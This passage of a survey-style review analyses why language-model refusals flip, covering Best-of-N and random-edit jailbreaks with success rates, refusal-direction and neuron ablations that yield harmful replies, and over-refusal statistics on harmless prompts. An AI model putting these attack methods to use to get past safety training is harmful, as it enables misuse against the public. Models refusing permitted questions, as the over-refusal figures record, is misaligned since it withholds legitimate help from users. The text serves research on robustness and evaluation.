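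The space is in effect the first token of the reply, so the experiment resembles the earlier ones in which researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer. Lin and colleagues could test two closed models because some companies let customers supply the start of a reply. The space had little effect on the rate of harmful replies, which stayed at 0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and went from 19% to 15% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A single digit in the same place raised the rates to 28% and 58%, respectively.

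Lin and colleagues trace the effect to training data. Because tokenizers usually attach a space to the next word, a space is rarely its own token. In 10,000 passages of web text, the token after a lone space was a number at least 96% of the time for five of six tokenizers, and 53% of the time for Falcon's. A model may therefore predict a number after a lone space, and a number at the start of a reply often begins a list of instructions.

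The replies only partly fit this explanation. Guanaco, Mistral and Vicuna never began a reply with a number until the space was added, and then did so in 82% to 98% of replies. Llama-7B never did, even with the space, although its rate of harmful replies rose from 1% to 92%.

A training experiment supports the broader explanation that these models were not used to replying after a lone space. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 examples, but added a space token to one copy's examples. That copy later gave harmful replies to 23% of requests that ended in a space, compared with 99% for the other. The copy trained with the space was still vulnerable to other punctuation. Llama-2, which the space did not affect, normally begins every reply with a space.

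The researchers read 80 of the replies and agreed with the phrase search on 74. The six errors included harmless answers, refusals in other languages and gibberish. Gibberish was more common after characters other than a space. Nobody tested whether the remaining replies would help a person do harm. In one published example, the model responded to a request for fake news by writing that the moon had landed on the White House.

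### Random changes inside the request

Ordinary users can change only their own part of the prompt. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how random changes to that part affect 17 open models and GPT-4o. They made 25 altered versions of each of 450 requests from SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 kinds of unsafe request. Each edit involved a number of characters equal to 5% of the request's length. Some edits replaced or deleted characters, or inserted random ones in scattered places. Others added a single random string at the start, at the end or somewhere in between. In the main tests the models used greedy decoding, so differences between responses to the versions came almost entirely from the edits.

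A person can still read a request with one character in 20 missing, so these edits mostly keep its meaning. They probably introduce more errors than most people make when typing.

Another model judged whether each reply complied with the original request. With 25 replies per request, the judge had many chances to be wrong, so the researchers labeled 1,220 sets of replies by hand. For requests with random replacements, the judge flagged at least one reply as compliant in 19.7% of the sets in which people found none. Vega and colleagues therefore counted a request with replacements as successful only if the judge flagged at least three replies, and a request with deletions only if it flagged at least two.

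The table shows the percentage of requests that counted as successes. The last column comes from 25 replies to the unedited request at temperature 1.

| Model | One greedy reply, no edits | 25 deletions, two flagged | 25 deletions, one flagged | 25 samples, no edits, one flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | 29.8% | 38.2% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 40.0% | 47.8% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 25.6% | 33.1% | 34.0% |
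| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | 38.0% | 49.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | 66.4% | 76.0% | 77.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | 61.3% | 68.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 44.2% | 49.1% | not tested |

Even by the stricter count, random deletions raised every model's rate by 9 to 21 percentage points. But asking the same question 25 times at temperature 1 often worked as well. When one flagged reply was enough to count for either method, deletions did clearly better for Llama 2 and Phi 3, repeating the question did much better for Vicuna, and the two methods were within 3 points of each other for the other three models. Much of the attacker's gain in these tests therefore comes from having 25 tries.

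Edits inside the request worked better than added strings. Under the stricter scoring, deletions raised Llama 2's rate by 14.7 points, while appending a random string raised it by 3.8. Changing more characters increased the effect, but lengthening the added string made little difference. Vega and colleagues suggest that edits inside the request break up the request's tokens, while a model can ignore a separate block of noise. This agrees with the earlier experiment on Qwen 1.8B, in which the model's activations still pointed strongly along the refusal direction after a random string was appended.

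Edits can also reveal damage from quantization that tests with unedited requests miss. Quantizing Llama 3 8B to 4-bit weights raised its compliance rate by only 1.1 percentage points on unedited requests, but by an average of 10.5 points across the six kinds of edit. The effect varies by model, and Qwen 2 7B's rate fell, perhaps because its replies became worse in general.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

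An attacker can make far more than 25 attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested a method that sends random variants of a harmful request until one gets a harmful reply or the number of tries reaches a limit, N. For text, it scrambles the letters in words, changes capitals at random and replaces some characters, but the request has to stay readable. The method needs no access to the model's internals and doesn't use failed attempts to choose later ones.

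"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested 159 requests from HarmBench, with up to 10,000 variants of each, at temperature 1. The success rate is the percentage of requests that got at least one harmful reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was 0.6% for a single unedited attempt, 41% for 100 variants and 78% for 10,000. GPT-4o's rate was 50% for 100 variants, which cost about $9, and 89% for 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate rose from 0% for one unedited attempt to 50% for 10,000 variants.

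In these tests, the edits worked clearly better than plain resampling. With 500 attempts per request, the success rate with edits was 3.5 to 22 times the rate for the unedited request, depending on the model. This result differs from that of Vega and colleagues, perhaps because Hughes and colleagues combined several kinds of edit and tested models that rarely complied with the unedited requests.

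Random sampling still contributed to these successes. When Hughes and colleagues repeated the test at temperature 0, the success rate after 10,000 variants fell by 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also took prompts that had worked once and sent each one 100 more times. At temperature 1, the prompts worked again in 46% of attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. At temperature 0, most prompts worked either nearly every time or almost never. The prompts that kept working had evidently crossed the boundary between refusal and compliance, while the others had probably succeeded by chance in sampling.

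The researchers found no pattern in which edits worked for which requests. The models also could not tell successful variants from failed ones when asked to compare them. This suggests that the method works by producing many different inputs, not through any particular edit.

People reviewed every reply that the automatic judge had flagged. They counted a reply as harmful if it gave information relevant to the request, even if incomplete. The rates therefore include some replies of little practical use, although Hughes and colleagues describe most successes as comprehensive.

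### How success grows with more tries

Some requests must be much harder than others. If all requests had the same chance of success per try, Claude's 41% after 100 tries would correspond to a chance of about 0.53% per try, and the rate would be over 99% after 1,000 tries. The actual rate was 78% after 10,000 tries.

Hughes and colleagues describe the slower growth with a power law:

−ln(ASR) = aN<sup>−b</sup>,

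where ASR is the success rate as a fraction, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Claude's figures at 100 and 10,000 tries give b ≈ 0.28, so every tenfold increase in tries roughly halves −ln(ASR). The formula then gives a success rate of about 62% at 1,000 tries. Using data from the first 1,000 text variants, the researchers predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 points. Their predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates.

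Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the growth does not follow a fixed power law. His model starts from the chance that one reply to an edited request is harmful:

p = exp(−α − η/T), up to a maximum of 1.

The number α measures how well the request resists, whatever the edit. The number η is an additional barrier that varies randomly from edit to edit, and T is the temperature. With one reply per edit, the success rate after N tries is

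ASR(N) = average over requests of [1 − (1 − p̄)<sup>N</sup>],

where p̄ is a request's average chance of success per try. The easy requests fall early, so later gains depend on the difficult ones.

Biroli fitted the statistical model to five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a typical request has an estimated 1.2% chance of success per try and about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. A request one standard deviation easier has a 7% chance per try and almost certainly succeeds within 100 tries. A request one standard deviation harder has a 0.2% chance per try and a 19% chance within 100 tries.

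In this model the exponent slowly increases with N, so a power law fitted to early tries would underestimate later success. That could explain why some of Hughes and colleagues' predictions were too low. The evidence is indirect because most of Biroli's experiments added random noise to the token vectors, which users cannot do by typing, although he reports that the same structure holds for character edits. He also set the noise strength to keep success rates low, so the spread between requests is more informative than the rates.

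Requests that need more tries on one model tend to need more on others. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by number of tries on each model, and the rankings correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 for most pairs of models. The correlations were lower, at 0.3 to 0.5, for a model defended by circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own harmful output.

### False alarms among thousands of tries

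More tries also make scoring errors more likely. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% over 1,000 refusals and nearly 100% over 10,000. An automated Best-of-N test could then report a successful attack on a model that refused every time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports how often this kind of error occurs. The researchers ran Best-of-N and four other attacks on Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 3. An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, flagged replies as harmful, and people then rated 6,642 of the flagged replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful.

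By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of these replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, so the judge was right about only 22% of them. The paper swaps the two percentages, giving 78% as the harmful share. That must be an error, because the paper also reports that the number of replies falls at each step from 1 to 5, so the harmful ratings, 3 to 5, could make up at most 60% of the total.

The 22% covers all five attacks and applies to one judge. According to the paper, Best-of-N benefited from false positives more than the other attacks did, and its success rate looked considerably lower after correction. Hughes and colleagues' results are less exposed to this problem because people checked the flagged replies. But the human ratings did not measure usefulness, since raters counted a reply as a success if the model was trying to comply, even when its instructions would fail in practice.

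There is little evidence on newer models. A later version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports that the attack is similarly effective against reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. None of the studies in this section names a model released after spring 2025, so the rates they report may not hold for current models.

### Typos and rewording

Best-of-N counts a request as successfully attacked after one harmful reply, however many refusals come before it, so it can't show whether a typical edit makes a model less safe. To measure that, researchers have to compare the reply to each original prompt with the reply to an edited version, and count changes from refusal to compliance as well as from compliance to refusal.

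Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, studied how typos and paraphrases of harmful requests affect several open models. The edits turned some refusals into unsafe replies and some unsafe replies into refusals, as one would expect if edits push prompts across the boundary from both sides. A model's overall refusal rate could then stay the same while its answers to individual requests change, as happened when Mistral-7B's cache was quantized.

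Typos also preserve meaning more reliably than paraphrases do. A misspelled word usually leaves the request clear, but a paraphrase may soften it or remove a detail that made it harmful. Random characters are a poor imitation of real typing errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues built a more realistic typo generator, based on keyboard layouts and typing habits, in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. They used it to test models on general language tasks rather than refusals, but it would also suit a study of refusals.

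### Escapes that cluster in a few requests

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) examined how escapes, variants that get full or partial compliance although the model refused the original, are spread across requests. The study used requests for malicious material such as ransomware notes and keyloggers, 65 for GPT-4o and 66 for GPT-4.1. Heverin made 25 variants of each request and labeled the replies by hand, which gave 3,274 usable runs.

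| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variants refused | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Variants that escaped | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Requests with at least one escape | 27.7% | 31.8% |
| Expected if escapes were independent | 67% | 74% |

The last row is a check against chance. If each variant of every request had the same 4.4% chance of escaping, the share of requests with at least one escape would be 1 − (1 − 0.044)<sup>25</sup>, or about 67%. Heverin found fewer than half as many such requests, so the escapes are concentrated in certain requests. GPT-4o's 71 escapes came from 18 requests, an average of about four per 25 variants. GPT-4.1's 87 escapes came from 21 requests.

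This clustering is consistent with the wide differences between requests in the Best-of-N results. It also explains how, in the same data, about a third of requests had an escape even though 95% of variants were refused, so neither figure is enough alone. A tester who tries one variant of each request will probably see refusals even for most of the vulnerable requests.

The type of material mattered more than the type of edit. Ransomware notes escaped in 16% of GPT-4o's runs and 24% of GPT-4.1's, while requests for malware code never did. To describe how mixed the outcomes are, Heverin uses Refusal Boundary Entropy:

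RBE = −Σ p<sub>c</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>c</sub>,

where p<sub>c</sub> is the share of replies that are refusals, partial compliance or full compliance. It is zero when every reply has the same label, and about 0.63 when four replies in 25 comply fully and the rest are refusals. The median for individual requests was zero in both models. Like Larsen's stability index, RBE measures only consistency.

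Heverin presents the study as exploratory, and its escape rates are hard to interpret, partly because many of the edits were not small. Some edits gave the model a role or made the request hypothetical, and others changed how much detail the request asked for. One group asked for a high-level or non-operational description, which a model can reasonably provide while refusing the original request. Some escapes are therefore correct answers to a milder question and do not count as flips in the sense used here.

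The label "partial compliance" also covers replies that refused but included some relevant information. Without these replies, the escape rates fall to 3.4% for GPT-4o and 3.6% for GPT-4.1. Heverin does not report having a second person check the labels or testing whether the material would work.

The study also lacks a control for sampling. Heverin confirmed that the models refused each original request but did not report sending it 25 more times unchanged. A request that a model answers in one run out of six would produce about four escapes in 25 runs even if the edits had no effect. The clustering would look the same, so the results are good evidence that some refusals are much less stable than others, but weak evidence that rewording causes the escapes.

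## Why small changes can lead out of a refusal

A typo can change whether a model refuses a request for burglary instructions, even though the request is just as harmful and the model can usually still interpret it correctly. This suggests that refusal depends on more than how harmful the model rates the request. In May 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed an explanation based on what they call refusal-escape directions. Changing a harmful prompt along one of these directions moves the model from refusing toward answering, without changing how harmful the model rates the prompt.

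### Refusal-escape directions

Suppose that two numbers describe a prompt: h, how harmful the model takes the request to be, and w, how unusual its wording is. Let the margin be

s = 2h − w − 1.

A request with h = 1.5 and w = 0 has a margin of 2, so the model refuses. By the distance formula from the first section, the nearest point on the boundary is 2/√5 ≈ 0.9 away, at h = 0.7 and w = 0.4. Moving there reduces the margin mostly by lowering h, the model's estimate of harm. If only the wording changes, h stays at 1.5 and the margin reaches zero at w = 2. This route is more than twice as long, but it leaves the model's estimate of harm unchanged. The w axis is therefore the refusal-escape direction. If the margin were 2h − 1, no such direction would exist, and changing the wording alone could never flip the refusal.

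In a real model, a prompt is a table X with one list of numbers per token. Chen and colleagues define the refusal-escape direction as

R(X) = P<sub>U(X)⊥</sub>( J(X)* Y ).

Y is a direction in the model's final activations that points from refusing toward answering. J(X)*Y uses the Jacobian J(X) to trace Y back to the input, which gives the gradient of the answering signal. U(X) contains the input directions that change the model's estimate of the harm, and P removes the part of the gradient that lies in U(X). In the example, the gradient toward answering is (−2, 1) and U is the h axis, so P leaves (0, 1).

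If s measures the signal along Y, a small change δ that preserves the reading of harm gives

s(X + δ) ≈ s(X) − R(X)·δ.

Such a change therefore affects refusal only to the extent that it points along R. Most random changes barely point along R, which fits the earlier finding that adding random strings to a request had little effect. In this theory, a successful jailbreak consists of many small steps whose effects add up until the model answers.

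### Where the directions come from

Chen and colleagues prove that R is exactly the sum of contributions from five parts of the network. Two of them, the attention layers and the feed-forward layers, have many adjustable weights. The other three are harder to control:

- **Normalization** rescales each token's activations by their overall size. Suppose the harm-related part of an activation is 3 and an unrelated part is 4. The overall size is 5, so the harm signal becomes 3/5 = 0.6. If the unrelated part grows to 10, the harm signal falls to about 0.29, although the harm-related part is still 3.
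- **Residual connections** add each layer's output to its input. Suppose more harm moves the input along (1, 0) and the layer's output along (0, 1), so their sum moves along (1, 1). A later layer that responds to (1, 1) will also respond if the input alone moves along (0, 1), which has nothing to do with harm.
- **The final readout** turns activations into logits. If harm moves the final activations along (1, 0) but the choice between refusing and answering depends on (0.8, 0.6), changes along the second axis affect refusal without affecting harm.

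Each of these contributions disappears only if the directions involved line up exactly. The proof shows that otherwise it is nonzero at inputs arbitrarily close to every harmful prompt in the region. To remove R, the attention and feed-forward layers, which also produce the model's helpful answers, would have to cancel the remaining contributions.

The proof that cancelling R exactly for harmful prompts can reduce helpfulness relies on a property of real-analytic functions, which are smooth functions that equal their own power series near every point. If two such functions agree on a small open region, they agree everywhere on the connected region around it. Exact cancellation for harmful prompts therefore also determines what the layers do for nearby harmless prompts. When good answers to harmless prompts require something different, no setting of the weights can produce both exact cancellation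 and good answers.

The theorem assumes that, for small changes, the model's reading of harm depends only on the directions in U(X). It also assumes that the calculations are real-analytic on one connected region that contains both harmful and harmless prompts. Finally, it assumes that the two requirements on the layers differ, which Chen and colleagues consider likely but do not prove for any actual model.

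An even bigger limitation is that the theorem requires exact cancellation. The logistic function σ(100(x − 0.5)) is real-analytic, yet it rises from about 0.00005 at x = 0.4 to about 0.99995 at x = 0.6. A network could similarly make R negligible for harmful prompts and still behave quite differently on harmless ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a practical defense may only need to make R small. The theorem therefore gives reason to doubt that training can remove every escape direction, but it does not establish a minimum loss of helpfulness.

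### The theory tested on successful jailbreaks

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. For each of five known attack methods, they collected 100 pairs of prompts per model, 2,500 in all. Each pair had a harmful prompt the model refused and a jailbreak version it answered. The researchers matched the tokens of the two versions, filled the gaps with vectors of zeros, and moved in a straight line from one set of vectors to the other.

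Many prompts drew a harmful answer well before the end of the line, often within the first 5% for the two Qwen3 models and typically between 20% and 60% for the Llama and Gemma models. The refusal-escape direction accounted for nearly all of the local movement toward answering, and the final readout made the most consistent contribution.

These results are weaker support than they appear, because the researchers had no independent measure of how the model represents harm. They assumed that refusal depends on harm alone at the original prompt, and they used the gradient there as the harm direction, which makes R zero there by construction. Once they added empty token positions, any effect of those positions on refusal counted as part of R, so a nonzero R was almost inevitable. The harm direction was also only one of many thousands, so almost any path would run mostly in other directions.

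The intermediate points don't correspond to real text either. Five percent of the way along, each changed token's vector is 95% old and 5% new. No word in the vocabulary has that vector, so nobody can type such a prompt, and a continuous direction that leads out of refusal may not lead to any real sentence. The experiment also lacked a comparison with failed jailbreaks or harmless edits, and it did not test whether reducing R makes attacks fail. Kwon's earlier finding, that a model still registers a request as harmful while it complies, is more direct evidence that detecting harm can be separate from deciding to refuse.

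### A band where replies disagree

Some prompts get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. *Furina* (Wu, Zhang and Gao, 2026) describes this with π(x), the probability that a sampled reply to prompt x complies. The model reliably refuses when π(x) is at or below a threshold τ<sub>−</sub> and reliably complies when it is at or above a higher threshold τ<sub>+</sub>. Prompts in between form an instability band. The paper doesn't set values for the thresholds, so its method can't yet assign a given prompt to the band.

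They rewrote harmful requests at four levels, from swapping a few words to placing the request in a new context, and sampled eight replies to each version at temperature 0.8. A prompt counted as unsafe if at least one of its eight replies contained useful harmful information, even if partial or hedged. They also measured how strongly each prompt activated the refusal direction and how much its eight replies differed in meaning, using the average distance between pairs of replies. The table gives the results for AdvBench requests.

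| Rewriting | Llama-2-7B: unsafe | Spread of replies | Refusal signal | Llama-3.2-3B: unsafe | Spread of replies | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.088 | 0.677 | 2% | 0.359 | 0.273 |
| Minor | 0% | 0.091 | 0.677 | 4% | 0.363 | 0.273 |
| Moderate | 1% | 0.099 | 0.551 | 26% | 0.267 | 0.254 |
| Heavy | 19% | 0.141 | 0.427 | 26% | 0.296 | 0.215 |
| New context | 42% | 0.147 | 0.083 | 90% | 0.153 | 0.035 |

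Although the rewritten requests kept the same malicious intent, the refusal signal weakened as unsafe replies became more common. This is what we would expect if refusal depends on the refusal direction. Wu and colleagues call it a decoupling because they would expect more dangerous inputs to activate stronger safety signals. The measurements don't show whether the model still represented the rewritten requests as harmful, as the theory of escape directions requires, or represented them as more innocent than the originals.

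Wu and colleagues take the gradual rise in unsafe prompts as proof of the band, but an average over prompts can rise gradually even if each prompt switches abruptly at a different level of rewriting. Llama-2-7B's 42% could mean that every prompt has about a 7% chance of an unsafe reply per try, or that 42% of prompts always get an unsafe reply and the rest never do. The spread of replies to a single prompt is better evidence, because it should peak inside the band, where refusals mix with answers. It peaked there for Qwen3-8B, but for Llama-2-7B it kept rising, and for Llama-3.2-3B it was highest when the model still refused almost everything.

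They also found that the model became less certain about each next token as the rewriting got heavier. But stock refusals are highly predictable, so the model may have been less certain because it was complying rather than because it was hesitating.

Larsen gives more direct evidence by plotting each prompt separately. Most prompts cluster together and consistently get refusals, while a smaller group gets mixed replies. The band therefore exists, but most of the harmful prompts in his test lie outside it.

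A sharp boundary between refusal and compliance can still produce a band of prompts with mixed results if the program samples tokens at random. If there are two possible opening tokens, one that refuses and one that complies, and the refusal token's logit is higher by 1, the model has a 22% chance of complying at temperature 0.8. If the logit is higher by 5, the chance is 0.2%. Under greedy decoding, the band should shrink to the prompts whose outcome rounding can change. The Best-of-N results fit this, since few of the successful prompts gave mixed results when repeated at temperature 0.

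Wu and colleagues' results provide little evidence about small edits. Minor rewriting changed the share of unsafe prompts by at most 2 percentage points in the table, and most of the increase came from rewrites that no longer resemble typos.

### Fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B

In August 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that 50 of the 350,208 feed-forward neurons in Qwen3-4B control the form of its refusals. Switching them off changed the response format on 80% of 520 harmful prompts. Unit 42 concludes that refusal depends on a small part of the network and recommends adding external filters, which Palo Alto Networks sells.

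The underlying paper is by Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*. Their method runs each harmful prompt twice, once as written and once with letters swapped in its key words. It then gives each neuron n a score:

I<sub>n</sub> = c<sub>n</sub> × Δa<sub>n</sub>.

Δa<sub>n</sub> is the change in the neuron's activation between the two runs, and c<sub>n</sub> measures how strongly its output favors refusal words over agreeable ones. A neuron scores highly only if the edit changes its activation and its output affects the choice between those words.

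The researchers ranked the neurons using 16 prompts and switched off the top 50, all in the last fifth of the network. On those prompts, the gap between the average logits of refusal words and agreeable words fell by 64%. On 200 HarmBench prompts not used in the ranking, it fell by 56.6%. Switching off 50 random neurons in the same layers changed the gap by 0.2%, which is strong evidence that the chosen neurons affect the opening words.

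When the format of a reply changed, the model usually still did not comply. Of the 520 replies, 296 (57%) changed from a stock refusal to a warning, for example that hacking someone's computer is illegal and unethical. These replies still decline the request, so they aren't flips. Liu and colleagues labeled three replies (0.6%) as compliance. All three had disclaimers, and the published excerpt of one condemns the request.

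They labeled 96 replies (18%) unclear. Some began to produce the requested content, such as an article denying climate change. Even if every unclear reply counted as compliance, compliance would total 99 of 520 replies, or 19%.

A smaller test in the paper seems to contradict this. With the same number of neurons switched off, 12 of 14 refused prompts (86%) flipped to "compliance". That is close to the 80% whose format changed in the larger test, so the smaller test probably counted warnings as compliance, although Liu and colleagues do not say so. The larger test's figures are more reliable because it used more prompts and separated warnings from compliance.

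The warnings continued even with 500 neurons switched off, so Liu and colleagues describe a thin layer of stock refusals over a more robust tendency to warn about harm. Unit 42's summary leaves out both that tendency and the low rate of compliance.

The neurons' importance also varies by model. Switching off 50 of them reduced the gap by about 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.2-3B, switching off 1,000 neurons flipped all 12 refused prompts, but about half of the replies were degraded, so some of those flips may be due to general damage to the model.

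When Liu and colleagues repeated the search with prompts about suicide, only 66% of the top 50 neurons matched the original set. Switching off the original 50 changed 7 of the replies to 17 such prompts from unclear to a firm refusal. A method that finds one set of neurons for refusal may therefore combine several partly separate mechanisms.

### One refusal direction or several

Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction could switch refusal on and off in each of 13 models, but later studies suggest that refusal has more than one component. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over safety, questions with missing information and tasks the model can't perform. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, or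 an angle of about 53 to 66 degrees.

Adding any of these directions to the activations nevertheless had a similar effect. The model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it worded the refusal. The overlap between directions helps explain this. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a push of 10 along one also moves the activations by 5 along the other, so a strong enough push along either one can trigger refusal.

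When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the model largely stopped refusing on safety grounds, but it still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Those refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction.

Evidence also suggests that safety refusals have several components. In *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) grouped the activations from 4,000 harmful prompts around 16 centers, then subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from each center to get 16 directions. They searched for the combination of two to seven directions whose removal led to harmful replies most often. The table compares this with removing a single direction, either computed from averages, as Arditi and colleagues did, or found by an optimization method. For five of the eight models, it shows the percentage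 of 159 HarmBench requests that drew a harmful reply.

| Model | One direction, from averages | One direction, optimized | Several directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.1% | 32.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.9% | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Qwen-14B | 74.8% | 45.9% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.1% | 89.3% | 93.7% |

Using several directions worked best in all eight models, but the size of the advantage varied. In Qwen2.5-3B, one direction did almost as well. In Gemma-2-9B, choosing a better single direction removes most of the apparent advantage. The two Llama models are the clearest evidence against a single direction, since even the optimized one left most refusals intact. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new method, because Piras and colleagues tried at least 128 combinations per model and kept the best.

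The directions that Piras and colleagues found are closely related, so they could be different parts of one mechanism. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a stricter test, a search for directions where removing one barely affects the others. The search found several, and each weakened refusal more than a random direction did. Each further direction had a weaker effect, either because the search became harder or because a model has only a few such directions.

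Refusal appears to have a strong shared component, which alone is enough to control refusal in some models, along with other components that differ by subject and model. This is compatible with a single margin, because several internal signals can contribute to the decision but the model still produces only one opening token. Since other components also contribute, a weak signal along one refusal direction does not guarantee that the model will comply.

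### Rounding and rewording

The approximation for refusal-escape directions can include rounding error as an extra term, ε:

new margin ≈ s(X) − R(X)·δ + ε.

Changing the batch size doesn't change the prompt, so δ is zero and only ε can flip the decision. Rounding errors are normally too small to flip a decision unless it is nearly tied, so escape directions don't help explain these flips. The gradient that defines R is also unreliable at the very small scales where Islam and colleagues found chaotic behavior.

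A change in wording can flip refusals with much larger margins than floating-point noise can, because δ is large and may point along R. Escape directions are a good explanation for why prompts found by a search keep working at temperature 0, and why a search can succeed where random changes of the same size fail. The approximation is rough for real edits, since replacing a token is a large jump.

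Sampling accounts for most of the instability band, because it can produce different replies even when the margin is the same on every run. Quantization changes the function s itself, and may disrupt refusal especially if refusal depends on directions that carry little of the signal.

A small margin therefore makes a refusal sensitive to both rounding and wording, so the same borderline prompts should often appear in both kinds of test. Larsen suggests that certain topics and phrasings are ambiguous to the model, which would produce such prompts. But the two sensitivities don't have a single cause, since a refusal with a large margin and a large R would persist through every change of batch and still be reversed by the right change of wording.

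None of the studies described so far measured both effects on the same prompts. A direct test would record each prompt's margin, then count its flips under different batch sizes and under typos. If the causes differ as proposed here, prompts whose margin exceeds the rounding error should not flip when the batch size changes, but some should still flip when typos are added.

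## Finding prompts on the boundary

Researchers need prompts with small margins to compare the effects of rounding and rewording on the same prompts, but such prompts are rare. At the flip rate that Study A implied, a tester who chooses prompts without regard to their margins needs about 1,900 for a good chance of seeing one flip. Searching specifically for small-margin prompts is much faster. The simplest search methods need only a model's replies, some also use its token probabilities, and the most directed ones need its weights.

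### Hand-written pairs

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones. They fall into ten types of 25, such as words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence in video games. The paper also includes 200 clearly unsafe counterparts, made with small edits. For example, a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) became one about killing a person. A well-trained model should answer the safe question in such a pair and refuse the unsafe one.

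Röttger and colleagues labeled every reply by hand and counted those that mixed refusing and answering as partial refusals. With Meta's original system prompt, Llama-2-70B-Chat fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters. The researchers conclude that the models reacted too strongly to particular words.

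Anyone who can send a model text can use such a collection. But it is short, public and fixed, so developers can train on it or on similar questions. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends the approach to 580 prompts of 12 types and adds a set of longer conversations in which the model must consider earlier turns.

### Current models on the public collections

In August 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) sent each of 7,664 prompts from ten public collections once to each of six models. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed that it was one. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused in four collections whose makers consider the prompts harmless. This section later describes how researchers generated the EvoRefuse prompts.

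| Collection | Prompts | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 sol | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe half | 250 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| EvoRefuse | 582 | 2.2 | 11.9 | 5.7 | 11.2 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2 | 32.8 | 9.9 | 25.9 | 19.3 | 7.0 |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.7 | 45.2 | 26.3 | 36.7 | 27.1 | 15.2 |

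XSTest no longer distinguishes these models, since the worst of them refused only seven of its 250 safe questions. FalseReject still does.

The figures leave out requests that a separate classifier blocked. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's classifier stopped 794 of the 7,664 prompts, slightly more than the 790 the model refused. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, recorded such blocks on about 41% of its items for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Its 3,696 blocked replies all came from four Claude models, and only 24 contained any text. A search that scores the model's wording would miss nearly all of these blocks. They also can't be used to measure the model's own margin, because a different program made the decision.

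General prompt collections can miss problems in a particular field. On the benign biology research prompts in *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 91.7% of 60 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%, though the trials cover only 12 prompts, each run five times. Framing also had a large effect on some models. Amazon Nova Pro refused in 0.6% of all trials in the standard version and 86.7% in one of four reframed versions.

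### Telling close calls from firm mistakes

A harmless prompt that a model refuses may still be far from the boundary. If the model refuses it every time, with a large margin, the boundary is in the wrong place, but rounding won't flip the decision.

The simplest way to tell the difference is to resend the prompt. Jordan did this four more times for every refused prompt outside the harmful collections, using each model's default sampling settings. The share of these prompts that drew both refusals and other replies ranged from 1.9% (GPT-5.6 sol) to 15.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). However, the two judges often disagreed about borderline replies, and under the most permissive way of counting, the share rose to between 21.8% and 34.5%, depending on the model. Jordan therefore treats the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

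Four repeats also miss many prompts. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, four replies will be mixed in 87.5% of cases. If it refuses 95% of the time, they will be mixed in only about 19%. A tester can save some effort by first setting aside prompts whose replies never change in wording, as in the output-instability check described earlier.

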